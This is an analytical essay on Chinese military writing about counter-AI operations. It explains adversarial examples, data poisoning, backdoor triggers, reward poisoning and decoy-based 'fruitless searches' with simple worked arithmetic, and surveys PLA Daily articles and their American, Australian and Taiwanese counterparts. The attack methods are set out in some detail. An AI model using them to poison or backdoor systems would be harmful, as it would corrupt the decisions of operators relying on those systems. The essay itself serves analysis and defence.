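# Chinese military writing on attacking enemy AI with adversarial machine learning

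## What are counter-AI operations, and how can an AI system be deceived?

Counter-AI operations are military actions that aim to deceive, degrade or destroy an opponent's AI. The target may be a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, the data it was trained on, or the computers that run it. Writers in and around the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, treat this as a distinct form of combat. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes planners who treat an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power as separate targets and look for a way to attack each. The attacks are either hard kills, which physically destroy a system, for example with a missile strike on a data centre, or soft kills, which disable it through deception, interference or corruption.

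Most of the soft kills exploit a weakness that computer scientists have known about for more than a decade. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Researchers have mostly studied this as a safety problem, since a car that misreads a road sign endangers its passengers, but it also has military uses. Chen (2022), in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, a paper from the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, starts from the kill chain, the steps of a strike (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Armed forces adopt AI to complete these steps faster. Chen reasons that if the AI is easy to fool, fooling it can delay an opponent's kill chain or stop the opponent from completing it.

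American officials and commentators have also considered attacking enemy AI. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nick Wager of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency said he saw as much opportunity as vulnerability in the weakness of autonomous systems. C4ISRNET's opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) called for an American doctrine of "AI counter measures" that would include polluting Chinese language models and attacking the supporting hardware with radio-frequency weapons.

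Chinese military writers also worry that their own AI is vulnerable. A commentary in the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), warned that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when they encounter "toxic data" (有毒数据), and added that in war each side routinely tries to break into the other's systems. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found adversarial manipulation among the risks their writers acknowledge.

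### Intelligentized warfare

The context for counter-AI operations is what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and striking. In 2020, Xi Jinping set out the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that each step builds on the one before. Mechanization supplies modern weapons, informatization connects them and draws digital data from them, and this produces so much data that only AI can manage it at the speed of battle. According to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, the term first appeared in an official document in the 2019 defence white paper, and no law or white paper defines it. The magazine treats as representative a definition by Li Minghai, a professor at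 China's National Defense University: integrated war on land, at sea, in air and space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, fought with intelligent weapons and matching tactics on the basis of an internet of things. An official definition may exist by now, because China Military Online's *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* links to a report on new words in a new edition of the PLA's glossary, the 军语.

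Chinese military writers expect to hand much of the work of war to machines, which gives an enemy reason to deceive those machines. An article in PLA Daily (2020) contrasted informatized war, with the "human in the loop", with intelligentized war, with "data in the loop", and concluded that the two sides would compete first for control of data. The Japanese defence researcher 飯田 (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, found that PLA authors expect unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front while people move to the rear and make decisions jointly with AI. 张 and 孟 (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, would have AI correlate data from every domain within seconds or milliseconds and build a picture of the battlefield that no human brain could assemble alone. Their algorithms would also judge which reports are reliable and screen out the rest. The commander would see what the software passes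 on, so an enemy who misled the software would also mislead the commander. 张 and 孟 expect a network of many such nodes to keep working when the enemy strikes a command post, but that would not protect it from a false report that every node accepts.

### The Chinese terms

The plainest Chinese name for the subject is 反人工智能作战, which appears in the title of a PLA Daily article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战 (20 May 2025). Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, translate the phrase as "counter-AI operations" in a footnote and as "anti-AI warfare" in their main text. The footnote is closer, because 反 means against or counter, 人工智能 means artificial intelligence, and 作战 means combat or operations, which is narrower than war (战争). The article's title uses both 作战 and 战争, and treats counter-AI operations as part of an intelligentized war. English-language writers also use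 "counter-intelligentized" warfare, a broader term that, taken literally, would cover action against the enemy's whole intelligentized way of fighting, including its drones and networks.

Three related terms are easy to confuse with counter-AI operations. 反无人作战, "counter-unmanned operations", concerns unmanned platforms, whether or not they carry AI. PLA Daily (2021) defined it as protecting against and countering the reconnaissance, jamming and strikes of unmanned forces, and gave the example of Armenia using mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles against Azerbaijani drones. A missile can shoot down a drone without interfering with its image-recognition software. *中共的「智能化作戰」概念發展* (Eastwood, 2019) lists 算法博弈, roughly a contest or game between algorithms, among the ideas that PLA theorists were then developing. Both sides use algorithms in such a contest, and attacking the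 other side's is only one way to win. 制智权, "command of intelligence", is what the two sides compete for. The term is modelled on 制空权, "command of the air", and the 2020 article on "data in the loop" treats it as a key support for victory.

Taiwanese authors use similar language with the PLA as the opponent. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革*, an article on PLA wargaming in a Taiwanese naval journal, includes "Anti-intelligentization Interference (Counter-AI)" among its keywords. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whose doctrine a text describes.

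### How a classifier learns, and why a small change can flip its answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, for example a patch of a satellite image to "armoured vehicle" or "something else". Engineers train it on many correctly labelled examples rather than writing a description of what an armoured vehicle looks like. The program contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its output is on each example. Training repeatedly changes the parameters by small amounts to lower the loss. The result is a boundary between the classes, and the label an input gets depends on which side of the boundary it falls.

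Training reinforces any feature that helps separate the examples, even one a person would consider irrelevant. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on sand, the model will treat sandy texture as evidence of a tank. The boundary between categories can also pass very close to ordinary-looking inputs, because nothing in training keeps it away from them.

An attacker can turn the procedure round. Instead of holding the examples fixed and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss, the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. In the standard notation, x is the input, y its correct label, f the model, L the loss, d the change and e the perturbation budget, which is the limit on how far the input may be altered. The attacker looks for

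maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

where ‖d‖ is the size of the change. The altered input x + d is an adversarial example if the model now gets it wrong. In a variant, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and searches for the change that brings the model closest to it.

Two features are enough to see this work. Suppose a classifier uses an object's heat against its background, x₁, and the roughness of its outline, x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Training has produced the score

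s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5

and a score above zero gives the label "armoured vehicle". A real vehicle measures 0.6 for heat and 0.5 for roughness. Its score is 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the label is right.

With a budget of 0.1, the attacker may move each measurement up or down by at most 0.1. The attacker lowers heat to 0.5, because it counts in favour of "vehicle", and raises roughness to 0.6, because it counts against. The new score is 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the system now labels the vehicle "something else". The usual logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−s)), rises from about 0.51 to about 0.85, the highest value this budget allows.

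The attack works only if the measurements change in the right directions. If the attacker lowers both measurements by 0.1, the score falls to 0.3. Raising both gives 0.5, and raising heat while lowering roughness gives 1.1. These changes are the same size as the successful one, but none of them flips the label. In a linear classifier, the largest possible drop in the score equals the budget multiplied by the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, which is 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7 in this example. Because the score starts at 0.4, any budget above 0.4 ÷ 7, or about 0.057, is enough to flip the label.

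The same arithmetic explains how changes too small to see can fool a classifier. Suppose a linear classifier takes a picture with 10,000 pixels, and its weights all have a size of 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the direction at each pixel were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. This is why a classifier can cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail against an adversarial pattern that is no stronger. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014.

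Modern image networks are nonlinear, but they often behave roughly linearly near any given input. The attacker computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats. The harmful change this finds is not guaranteed to be the worst one, so a model that withstands one attack may still fail against another that searches better. This caveat applies to every robustness platform, meaning software or a test service that runs standard attacks on a model and scores the result. It applies whether the platform reports attack success rate (the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong) or robust accuracy (the share of all test inputs the model still gets right).

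### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

The worked example assumed that the attacker could read the weights 4 and −3, which makes it a white-box attack, one that uses knowledge of the model's internals. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, refers to this kind when it describes adversarial attacks as techniques that analyse a neural network's parameters. A developer can always test its own model this way, but an enemy normally cannot use such an attack unless it has captured or stolen the software or the target is a copy of a public model.

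A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals. The Chinese review *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, divides these attacks into two groups. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the model and uses the outputs to find a change to the input that deceives it. Someone might do this with a commercial image-recognition service open to any paying customer. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the change on its own model and hopes that it also works on the target.

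How well an attack built on one model works on another, called transfer, depends on how alike the two models are. The change that defeated the toy classifier lowered heat by 0.1 and raised roughness by 0.1. Suppose another army's classifier uses the score 5x₁ − x₂ − 2.2. The unaltered vehicle gets 0.3 and the altered one −0.3, so the attack transfers. A classifier with the score 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.8 gives both versions 0.4, because greater roughness raises its vehicle score and cancels out the effect of lower heat. Real networks differ in far more complicated ways, and transfer remains an active research problem. Shu, Tu and Liu (2025) present their method as a response to the limited success and limited transfer of existing methods, which they blame on treating every part of an image alike.

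The attacks described so far target a model already in use, whereas data poisoning corrupts the data from which the model learns. For example, a program might separate tanks from lorries by heat alone, drawing its line halfway between the two averages. Ten lorries average 0.2 and the tanks average 0.8, so the line falls at 0.5. An opponent then adds five pictures of hot vehicles to the training data, each at 0.8 and labelled "lorry". The average for lorries rises to 0.4 and the line moves to 0.6. A tank at 0.55, which the clean program would have caught, now passes as a lorry even though the tank itself has not been altered. *人工智能安全*, a set of teaching slides by 冀 from Zhejiang University, lists poisoning, adversarial examples and model theft as separate classes of attack. Theft helps with the other two because an attacker with a stolen copy faces a white-box problem instead of a black-box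 one.

The poisoning described above makes a model worse in general, and good testing may reveal it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a chosen trigger. For example, a recognition model might label every vehicle correctly except those with a white triangle on the roof, which it labels "civilian". Unless the testers include a white triangle, the model scores as well as one without a backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the finished model before delivery. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese military writers include backdoors among the vulnerabilities that the PLA itself could face in adopting AI.

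Many published experiments edit an image file directly. An army can seldom do this, because the enemy's camera produces the image. The army instead needs a physical attack, which uses a real object or signal that a sensor records. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) reported a civilian example in which the Chinese company Tencent's security lab deceived a Tesla's AI through the car's sensors, in one case with a pattern hidden on a television screen. A physical pattern has to work despite distance, viewing angle, weather and sensor distortion, none of which affect an edited file.

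Defences exist for most of these attacks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe three defences against adversarial examples: training the model on such examples with the correct labels, detecting suspicious inputs before they reach the model, and removing the disturbance from the input. But they find shortcomings in the research on both attack and defence.

### Camouflage for people and patterns for models

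Traditional camouflage hides an object from human observers by lowering contrast, breaking up an outline or cooling a hot surface. It will often defeat a classifier as well, because it removes evidence that both rely on. If a thermal net lowers the heat of the vehicle in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.3, the score falls to −0.8 and the model misses the vehicle. A soldier with a thermal camera might well miss it too. The net's change of 0.3 is three times the budget of 0.1.

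A decoy deceives an AI system by supplying false evidence. According to Defense One, the PLA's counter-AI measures include coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat or engine-vibration profile of another platform. A model can misidentify the vehicle even when it is working as its designers intended, because its input does resemble the other platform.

An adversarial pattern exploits the gap between the model's decision boundary and human judgement. It changes the few features that most affect the model's output and leaves enough of the others for a person to recognise the object. The pattern can be conspicuous. An adversarial patch covers only a small area, but the attacker can make the change within that area as strong as they like. A vehicle with a garish printed panel on its roof could therefore be obvious to any human analyst and still receive the wrong label from the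 model. Conversely, a camouflage net that fools every human observer may fail against a model that relies on a cue the net does not hide, such as a shadow or the spacing of vehicles in a column.

One object can be both camouflage and an adversarial pattern. A designer can search for a pattern that misleads a model and restrict the search to colours and shapes that also blend into a forest. *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, classes its adversarial patch as 伪装欺骗, "camouflage and deception", a term that would apply equally well to a net or an inflatable tank. The researchers built their own neural-network classifier as the target and designed the patch to push it towards a wrong class of their choosing. When a Chinese paper claims to have deceived intelligent reconnaissance, the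 reader has to check the method section to learn whether the researchers hid the object, imitated another one, or computed a pattern against a particular model. A computed pattern may stop working when the opponent installs a different model, while a net that hides an engine's heat will still hide it.

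## Who in the Chinese military writes about attacking AI, and since when?

PLA authors were describing war as a contest between algorithms by 2019. In 2021 some warned that attacks on AI were a danger to their own side, and in 2025 two authors wrote an article about attacking the enemy's AI. These texts appeared in the newspaper PLA Daily, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA has decided to do.

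### From "algorithm competition" to counter-AI operations

Li Minghai, the National Defense University professor whose definition of intelligentized warfare Toyo Keizai treats as representative, published an early version of the idea on 19 January 2019. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he expected the emphasis in war to shift from "systems confrontation", a clash between networks of sensors, command posts and weapons, to "algorithms competition". The side with better algorithms would process its data in time, predict how the battle would develop and choose the best way to fight before the battle began. In the passages the newspaper quoted, Li wanted the PLA to have the better algorithms but didn't propose degrading the enemy's.

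On 11 February 2020, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng came slightly closer to writing about attacks on AI, in the PLA Daily article that described intelligentized war as having "data in the loop". They wanted the PLA to build advantages in data, computing power and algorithms, and then connect these to its weapons. Almost all of this concerns China's own strength, but they also wrote that by running through its own decisions efficiently, the PLA would trap the first two steps of the enemy's decision-making, observing and orienting, in an endless loop (无限死循环). Programmers use 死循环 for code that never stops repeating. Li and Zhao expected speed to create the loop, and they described no way of interfering with enemy software.

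A year after a PLA Daily essay on the risks of AI in May 2020, *警惕智能化作战新挑战* ("Be alert to the new challenges of intelligentized operations") appeared on 18 May 2021. In it, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu (2021) argued that as AI became more important in joint operations, ways of fighting against it were bound to appear. They gave three examples without defining them: multidimensional information interference, "data luring" (数据诱骗战) and "algorithm counterbalancing" (算法制衡战). The examples come at the end of a paragraph about growing threats to survival, after hypersonic missiles and surprise attacks by swarms, so the three writers were thinking of what an enemy might do to the PLA. They also warned that AI systems are full of "black boxes" with blind spots that people can't foresee.

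On the same newspaper page in 2021, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao recommended dummy targets, feints, camouflage nets and colour-changing clothing to weaken the enemy's ability to see. They didn't consider that the enemy might be using an image-recognition program. The two essays on that page were unrelated, but together they contained the elements of counter-AI deception.

Two months later Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021) wrote about unmanned and counter-unmanned operations in *矛与盾的角力与争锋*. Their slogan "groups against intelligence" (以群反智) means using formations of aircraft, artillery, air defences and armour to shoot down drones, though it sounds like a reference to counter-AI operations. Their examples of deception include Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011, which they attributed to electronic trickery, but they didn't discuss misleading an AI model.

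Defence engineers were also discussing "intelligent attack" and "intelligent defence" by 2024. *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向*, by Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (2024) of an engineering institute in Chongqing, treats the two as a pair and calls for faster work on a system that covers both.

Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie's article on counter-AI operations followed in PLA Daily on 20 May 2025, and divided an enemy's AI into parts to attack. Morris and colleagues count it among seven articles on military uses of data that the newspaper ran that month. They read it as a response to the expectation that opponents such as the United States will rely heavily on AI. On 21 May, the South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields of the future* (2025) quoted Lyle Goldstein of Brown University, who said the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics".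 The earlier articles suggest the PLA moved more slowly, since they mostly discussed how it should use AI and mentioned attacks on AI only in a phrase or a sentence.

The articles of 2026 don't show a rapid build-up either. In January, 裴 and 石 (2026), of the National Defense University's College of Military Management, wrote about drones and the lasers, microwaves and interceptors that might stop them. They forecast that "algorithm confrontation" (算法对抗) would become more important. In November, 张 and 孟 wrote about how commanders should think. They advised commanders to have AI estimate the probability of each enemy course of action, and to accept a satisfactory plan in time instead of searching for the best one. Neither article is about counter-AI operations, and Kang and Li's remains the clearest public PLA text on the subject.

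### The institutions

The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main research institute for strategy and doctrine. It helps draft the regulations that tell units how to fight, and it publishes *Science of Strategy* (战略学), a standard text on Chinese military thought. 飯田 uses the 2013 edition to show how the PLA understood war before AI became central to its thinking. According to that edition, the elements of war are matter, energy and information, and information had changed warfare, which once relied on physical destruction.

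The National Defense University educates senior officers and officials. Li Minghai, a senior colonel, teaches in its National Security College. The university's professors are influential because they have time to write and an audience of future commanders, but they don't issue orders.

The National University of Defense Technology trains the PLA's engineers and carries out much of its technical research. Its college in Hefei is called the College of Electronic Engineering in English, but its Chinese name, 电子对抗学院, means "college of electronic countermeasures", so jamming and deceiving sensors is an established subject there. The university also builds the kind of AI an enemy would want to attack. According to 張志威, writing in a Taiwanese naval journal in June 2026, the university's College of Systems Engineering developed Battle Skull (战颅), a program that plans operations in wargames. In a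 simulated sea battle in 2020, Battle Skull used its own decoy tactics to make its opponent waste ammunition.

The army, navy, air force and rocket force each have their own academies, which train officers for that service and tend to study its problems. Operational units also publish. For example, Morris and colleagues list a conference paper by members of Unit 63610 in Xinjiang on defeating hypersonic missiles.

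PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Its Military Forum page (军事论坛) carries essays on how wars may be fought. Bylines usually give a name but no rank or unit, so readers can't tell whether an author drafts doctrine at the Academy of Military Sciences or serves in a brigade that has never used the technology.

### How much authority do the texts have?

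No official PLA doctrine on counter-AI operations is public. One may exist in secret, since the PLA doesn't publish its combat regulations. The new edition of the PLA's glossary may define the term. An entry there would show that the PLA had adopted the term, but it wouldn't contain instructions for units.

The Chinese government's official publications are much more general. In the 2019 defence white paper, as Toyo Keizai quotes it, the government said only that intelligentized warfare was beginning to appear. The military strategic guideline, which ranks above the combat regulations, sets the kind of war the PLA must prepare to win. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, published in December 2024, Chai and Hsieh (2024) of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research gave that guideline as "winning informatized war". They thought the PLA might later change it to intelligentized war. So at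 that date the guideline did not yet include intelligentized war, the broader concept to which counter-AI operations belong.

Textbooks such as *Science of Strategy* are the next most authoritative sources. An institution puts its name on them and teaches from them, so their ideas are probably widely accepted. But they take years to write and may be behind current thinking by the time officers read them.

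A Military Forum essay has much less authority. The editors would not accept open opposition to the Party's line, but they do want discussion, and the page has a column called "contending views" (观点争鸣) and gives an e-mail address. In the February 2020 issue, Zhao Guolin and two co-authors urged the PLA to write combat regulations for using AI in cyber and electronic warfare, with principles, typical tactics and command procedures. They would have had little reason to ask for such regulations if they already had them. The editors also print claims that are not reliable evidence of Chinese capabilities. They ran Yang and Gao's July 2021 article beside an essay by Hu Jianxin describing weather weapons that can cause earthquakes and tsunamis.

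Specialists write journal articles for other specialists, and a good article contains a method that others can check, which a newspaper essay almost never does. An article such as Tong and Huang's is evidence of what a particular institute is thinking about, but it does not require any military unit to act on it.

Outside analysts use these texts because they have few others. RAND (2026) based its assessment of the PLA's AI modernization up to mid-2025 on open PLA publications and statements. This is a reasonable way to learn what Chinese officers worry about and hope to do. But several independent authors making the same point in different publications would be stronger evidence than one article, however detailed. Much of what the PLA's own newspaper has published on counter-AI operations as a distinct form of combat comes from Kang and Li.

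### The same idea in the United States, Australia and Taiwan

American defence specialists were publicly advocating attacks on enemy AI six years before Kang and Li. At a conference that Breaking Defense covered in February 2019, Mike Kramer of the Pentagon's Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization called enemy autonomy an "attack surface", meaning the points where an attacker can get in. He wanted to attack "the autonomy, not just the platform". Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University explained how, using the AI stack, a diagram that a colleague had drawn to help engineers build AI. In the diagram, planning depends on models of the world, which depend on machine learning, which depends on accurate data and computing power. Shaneman said that disturbing any one layer would bring down the rest.

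In March 2025, two months before Kang and Li's article, C4ISRNET published a call for American countermeasures against Chinese AI. The author proposed polluting language models, damaging hardware, exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders, and applying Conway's Law, the observation that an organisation's software tends to mirror the way its people communicate. Studying the organisation might therefore reveal where its software is weak.

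An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, opens with a fictional battle against Chinese drones and missiles in 2035. It argues that because Australia is short of money, it should try to break its adversaries' AI instead of building the most AI itself. It proposes two concepts, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", which would exploit AI's need for data and its reliance on predictable behaviour. The essay exaggerates how far behind Australia is. It gives American spending on AI in 2022 as about $875 billion, but its own table puts pledged US defence research spending on AI at between $0.8 billion and $2.5 billion a year.

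Taiwan has a more immediate reason to deceive Chinese AI, because its navy plans to survive the start of a war partly by hiding. 張志威, a retired army colonel, fears that a Chinese Academy of Sciences program called Prophet (先知) could locate hidden ships from incomplete data. He recommends electronic warfare systems that produce false heat, sound and radio signatures, along with camouflage that changes with its surroundings. He hopes the false data will make the PLA's models "overfit" or misjudge. A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones. False signatures could therefore cause overfitting only if the PLA collected them and trained its models on them, which would be a form of data poisoning.

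China may have a similar motive. Chai and Hsieh judge that China can't soon overtake the United States in military AI, but that the PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular areas or finding new tactics for existing equipment. Disrupting American AI would fit that approach, because it would make the American lead less useful.

### What did PLA authors take from American sources?

Chinese military writers borrowed American vocabulary. The "observe" and "orient" steps in the February 2020 article come from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. On the same page, Zhao Guolin and his co-authors put the American term "cognitive electronic warfare" in quotation marks and devoted a section to it.

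They also drew evidence from other countries' wars, many of them American. To show that combat was getting faster, Li Shihua and his co-authors listed the time needed to complete one OODA loop: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. Yang and Gao compared the price of a Predator drone, about $3 million, with that of an F-22 fighter, about $123 million. They also described how Israel used drones in 1982 to lure Syrian operators into switching on their radars, then destroyed the radars with missiles. Goldstein told the South China Morning Post that the war in Ukraine and American talk of a "hellscape", a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones, had been "wake-up calls" for the PLA.

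It is harder to show that they borrowed the plan of attack. Kang and Li's targets (data, algorithms and computing power) closely match the layers of Carnegie Mellon's AI stack. But in February 2020 Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng had already listed the same three as strengths for the PLA to build, and engineers everywhere describe AI in these terms. A Chinese author could have turned that list into a list of targets without reading American work. PLA Daily essays have no footnotes, so nobody can settle the question from the texts.

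American writing also reaches Taiwanese officers in Chinese translation. In April 2025 a Taiwanese army journal printed a translation of *Integrated Warfare* (2025), an American article on how US special forces could counter Chinese special forces equipped with AI. When 張志威 explained the PLA's "contest between algorithms" to Taiwanese naval officers, he cited a Chinese translation of Eastwood's 2019 essay, also an American text.

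## Which parts of an enemy's AI do PLA authors propose to attack?

PLA authors propose to attack an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power. PLA Daily published this scheme in May 2025, in a series called Intelligentized Warfare Panorama, and Defense One summarised it in English without naming the authors. Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie very probably wrote it, because Morris and colleagues cite an article by them on counter-AI operations from page 7 of PLA Daily's 20 May issue. Morris and colleagues describe the article only briefly, as a call to anticipate and counter an adversary's algorithms and decision loops. Defense One gives far more detail but mixes the article with other PLA commentary, so Kang and Li may not have proposed every method it lists.

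Each of the three parts is open to attack because of a shortcoming in how AI works. *Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation*, a 2020 review by Zhang, Shi and colleagues from a civilian university in Beijing, lists these shortcomings. Military AI needs large numbers of examples, which a battlefield may not supply in time. It is software, so it may contain flaws that an enemy can attack. It also uses a lot of power, while equipment in the field runs on limited batteries.

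### Data

Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng's February 2020 article in PLA Daily describes how the data part of an AI system should work without interference. Satellites, drones, underwater sensors, electronic surveillance and other sources feed a shared store of battlefield data. Software cleans the data, ties it to a common time and place and picks out patterns, with people only assisting. An enemy's system presumably works similarly. Krohley (2025) writes in *Anchoring Intelligence* that the American military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs.

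An attacker can put false data in a model's live feed, which causes wrong answers while the deception lasts, or in its training set, which can leave the model giving wrong answers until its owner notices and retrains it.

Altered signatures, such as coatings that make one vehicle resemble another, affect the live feed and require no access to the enemy's computers. Junk data can also enter through the sensors. A PLA Daily (2021) essay on false data gave the example of the Normandy landings. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft over Calais for every one they sent over Normandy, and they kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. A program that estimated the landing site from each area's share of the flights would have given Calais a probability of two thirds. Software that removes corrupted records would not have helped, because the flights were real and every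 record of them would have been accurate. The essay predicted that such deception would spread from people to machines and continue in peacetime as well as in war.

Armies collect much of their training data in peacetime. Corrupted samples enter at this stage, and PLA writers expect a model trained on them to misclassify real targets. Shifting a model's dividing line takes more false samples when the enemy has more genuine data. In the earlier example of a program that separates tanks from lorries by heat, five false pictures among ten genuine ones moved the line from 0.5 to 0.6. With 10,000 genuine lorry pictures, five false ones would move it by less than 0.001, and the attacker would need 5,000 to move it to 0.6. A backdoor can require far fewer, because the genuine data contains no examples that contradict the trigger. Either attack works only if the enemy collects the false samples,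 accepts their labels and trains on them.

This is data poisoning as researchers use the term. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the American Lieber Institute, proposes the same thing as covert action against adversaries' training data. The Chinese phrase "data pollution" is looser. When China's Ministry of State Security warned about polluted data in August 2025, it meant false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). Such material can get into a training set without anyone intending to harm the model. A Chinese text that recommends "polluting" enemy data may therefore mean a calculated attack on a training set, or merely spreading a lot of false or biased material.

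### Algorithms

The algorithm turns data into a decision, such as a label for an object, a route for a drone or a plan for a commander. According to Defense One's summary, attackers could make it decide badly with crafted inputs, "logic tricks", corrupted reward signals and fruitless searches.

Crafted inputs, or adversarial examples, reach the model through the same sensors as an altered signature. But they exploit a weakness specific to one model or several similar ones, so the attacker has to know or guess that weakness.

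Defense One doesn't define "logic trick", but the term most likely means a situation in which the enemy's program follows its rules correctly and does something harmful. For instance, an air-defence program might hold fire whenever an aircraft transmits a valid friendly code, so an attacker who copied the code could fly past it. The trick would work even if the program didn't use machine learning, and it would also fool a human operator following the same rule.

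The proposal about reward signals concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the program to make the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An attacker who falsifies the rewards can teach the program bad habits, which researchers call reward poisoning. But training normally ends before an army puts the program into service. From then on the program acts on what it has learned and usually receives no rewards, so an attacker on the battlefield has no reward signal to corrupt. To poison the rewards, the attacker would have to get into the enemy's training simulator, or face a system that goes on learning in the field.

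The "fruitless searches" make more sense if the target is a program that plans during the battle by scoring possible actions with a formula. Suppose a reconnaissance drone scores each area by the number of new detections it expects there, minus 0.1 for every minute of flight. A valley ten minutes away holds three real guns and scores 3 − 1 = 2. Another valley, equally far away, holds twelve cheap decoys and scores 12 − 1 = 11. The drone goes to the decoys, and if they move about and count as new each time, it stays there. The attacker doesn't have to alter the program, because its formula already rewards detections instead of confirmed targets. The designers could correct this by lowering an area's score whenever a closer look finds no real target.

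Defense One also cites commentary by PLA analysts who see joint operations as a contest between algorithms. They recommend testing how the enemy's algorithms make decisions, which corresponds to a query attack. But an army testing an air-defence network may have to risk an aircraft for each query, and it sees only whether the enemy turns on a radar or launches a missile, not the probabilities inside the model. The enemy may also change the software between tests.

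The same analysts recommend manoeuvring in unexpected ways. A model that forecasts enemy movements learns from past movements and tends to become less reliable when new ones differ, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Unexpected manoeuvring is a weak form of attack, because merely unusual behaviour may confuse the model, have no effect, or expose the unit to dangers that the usual manoeuvre avoids.

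In 2019 Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated a much more precise method. They trained simulated robots to beat particular opponents in two-player contests, and some won by falling over or flailing, which disrupted the opponent's program. They found this behaviour by running huge numbers of matches against an unchanging copy of the opponent. An army without a copy of the enemy's program, or a good imitation of it, would have to guess which odd manoeuvre would work.

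### Computing power

Li and Zhao wanted the PLA to combine cloud storage, cloud computing and "cloud intelligence" so that central computers could recognise images, text and sound, relate them to each other and forecast events. Defense One reports two ways to deprive an enemy of such a system. One is to strike data centres and the links to them with missiles or cyberattacks. The other is to create a flood of electromagnetic noise that ties up scarce computing resources and slows decision-making.

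Destroying a data centre that trains models delays the next version, but the versions already copied to drones and ships keep working. If the centre runs models for units in the field, those units lose the service at once, unless another centre takes over. Cutting the link between the centre and the units also stops the service for as long as the link is down. Zhang, Shi and colleagues considered military data links a weak point because they are slow and an enemy can easily detect and intercept them.

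Defenders can spread the risk. A People's Daily article of January 2026, which Chinascope summarised, recommends redundant links and mobile monitoring stations against AI-powered electronic warfare, and China's opponents can take similar precautions. But Burdette and his co-authors, in a study that Global Times published in Chinese, think AI may produce a more centralised "hive brain" through which commanders control more units in finer detail. Destroying the centre does more damage to a more centralised army.

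The argument for saturation, as Defense One reports it, is harder to accept because noise doesn't necessarily make a computer do more calculations. A typical image-recognition network performs the same number of calculations on a picture of static as on a picture of a tank. Noise that blinds a radar can reduce the amount of computation, because the computer has fewer objects to track.

False targets create more work for a tracking program, which has to decide which new detections belong to which known objects. With 50 known objects and 50 new detections, a simple program compares 2,500 pairs. If the enemy adds 500 false detections, it compares 27,500, eleven times as many. Once detections arrive faster than the computer can process them, delays grow quickly. A computer that processes 100 detections a second and receives 120 will have 12,000 waiting after ten minutes. Each new detection will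 then wait two minutes, during which a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres.

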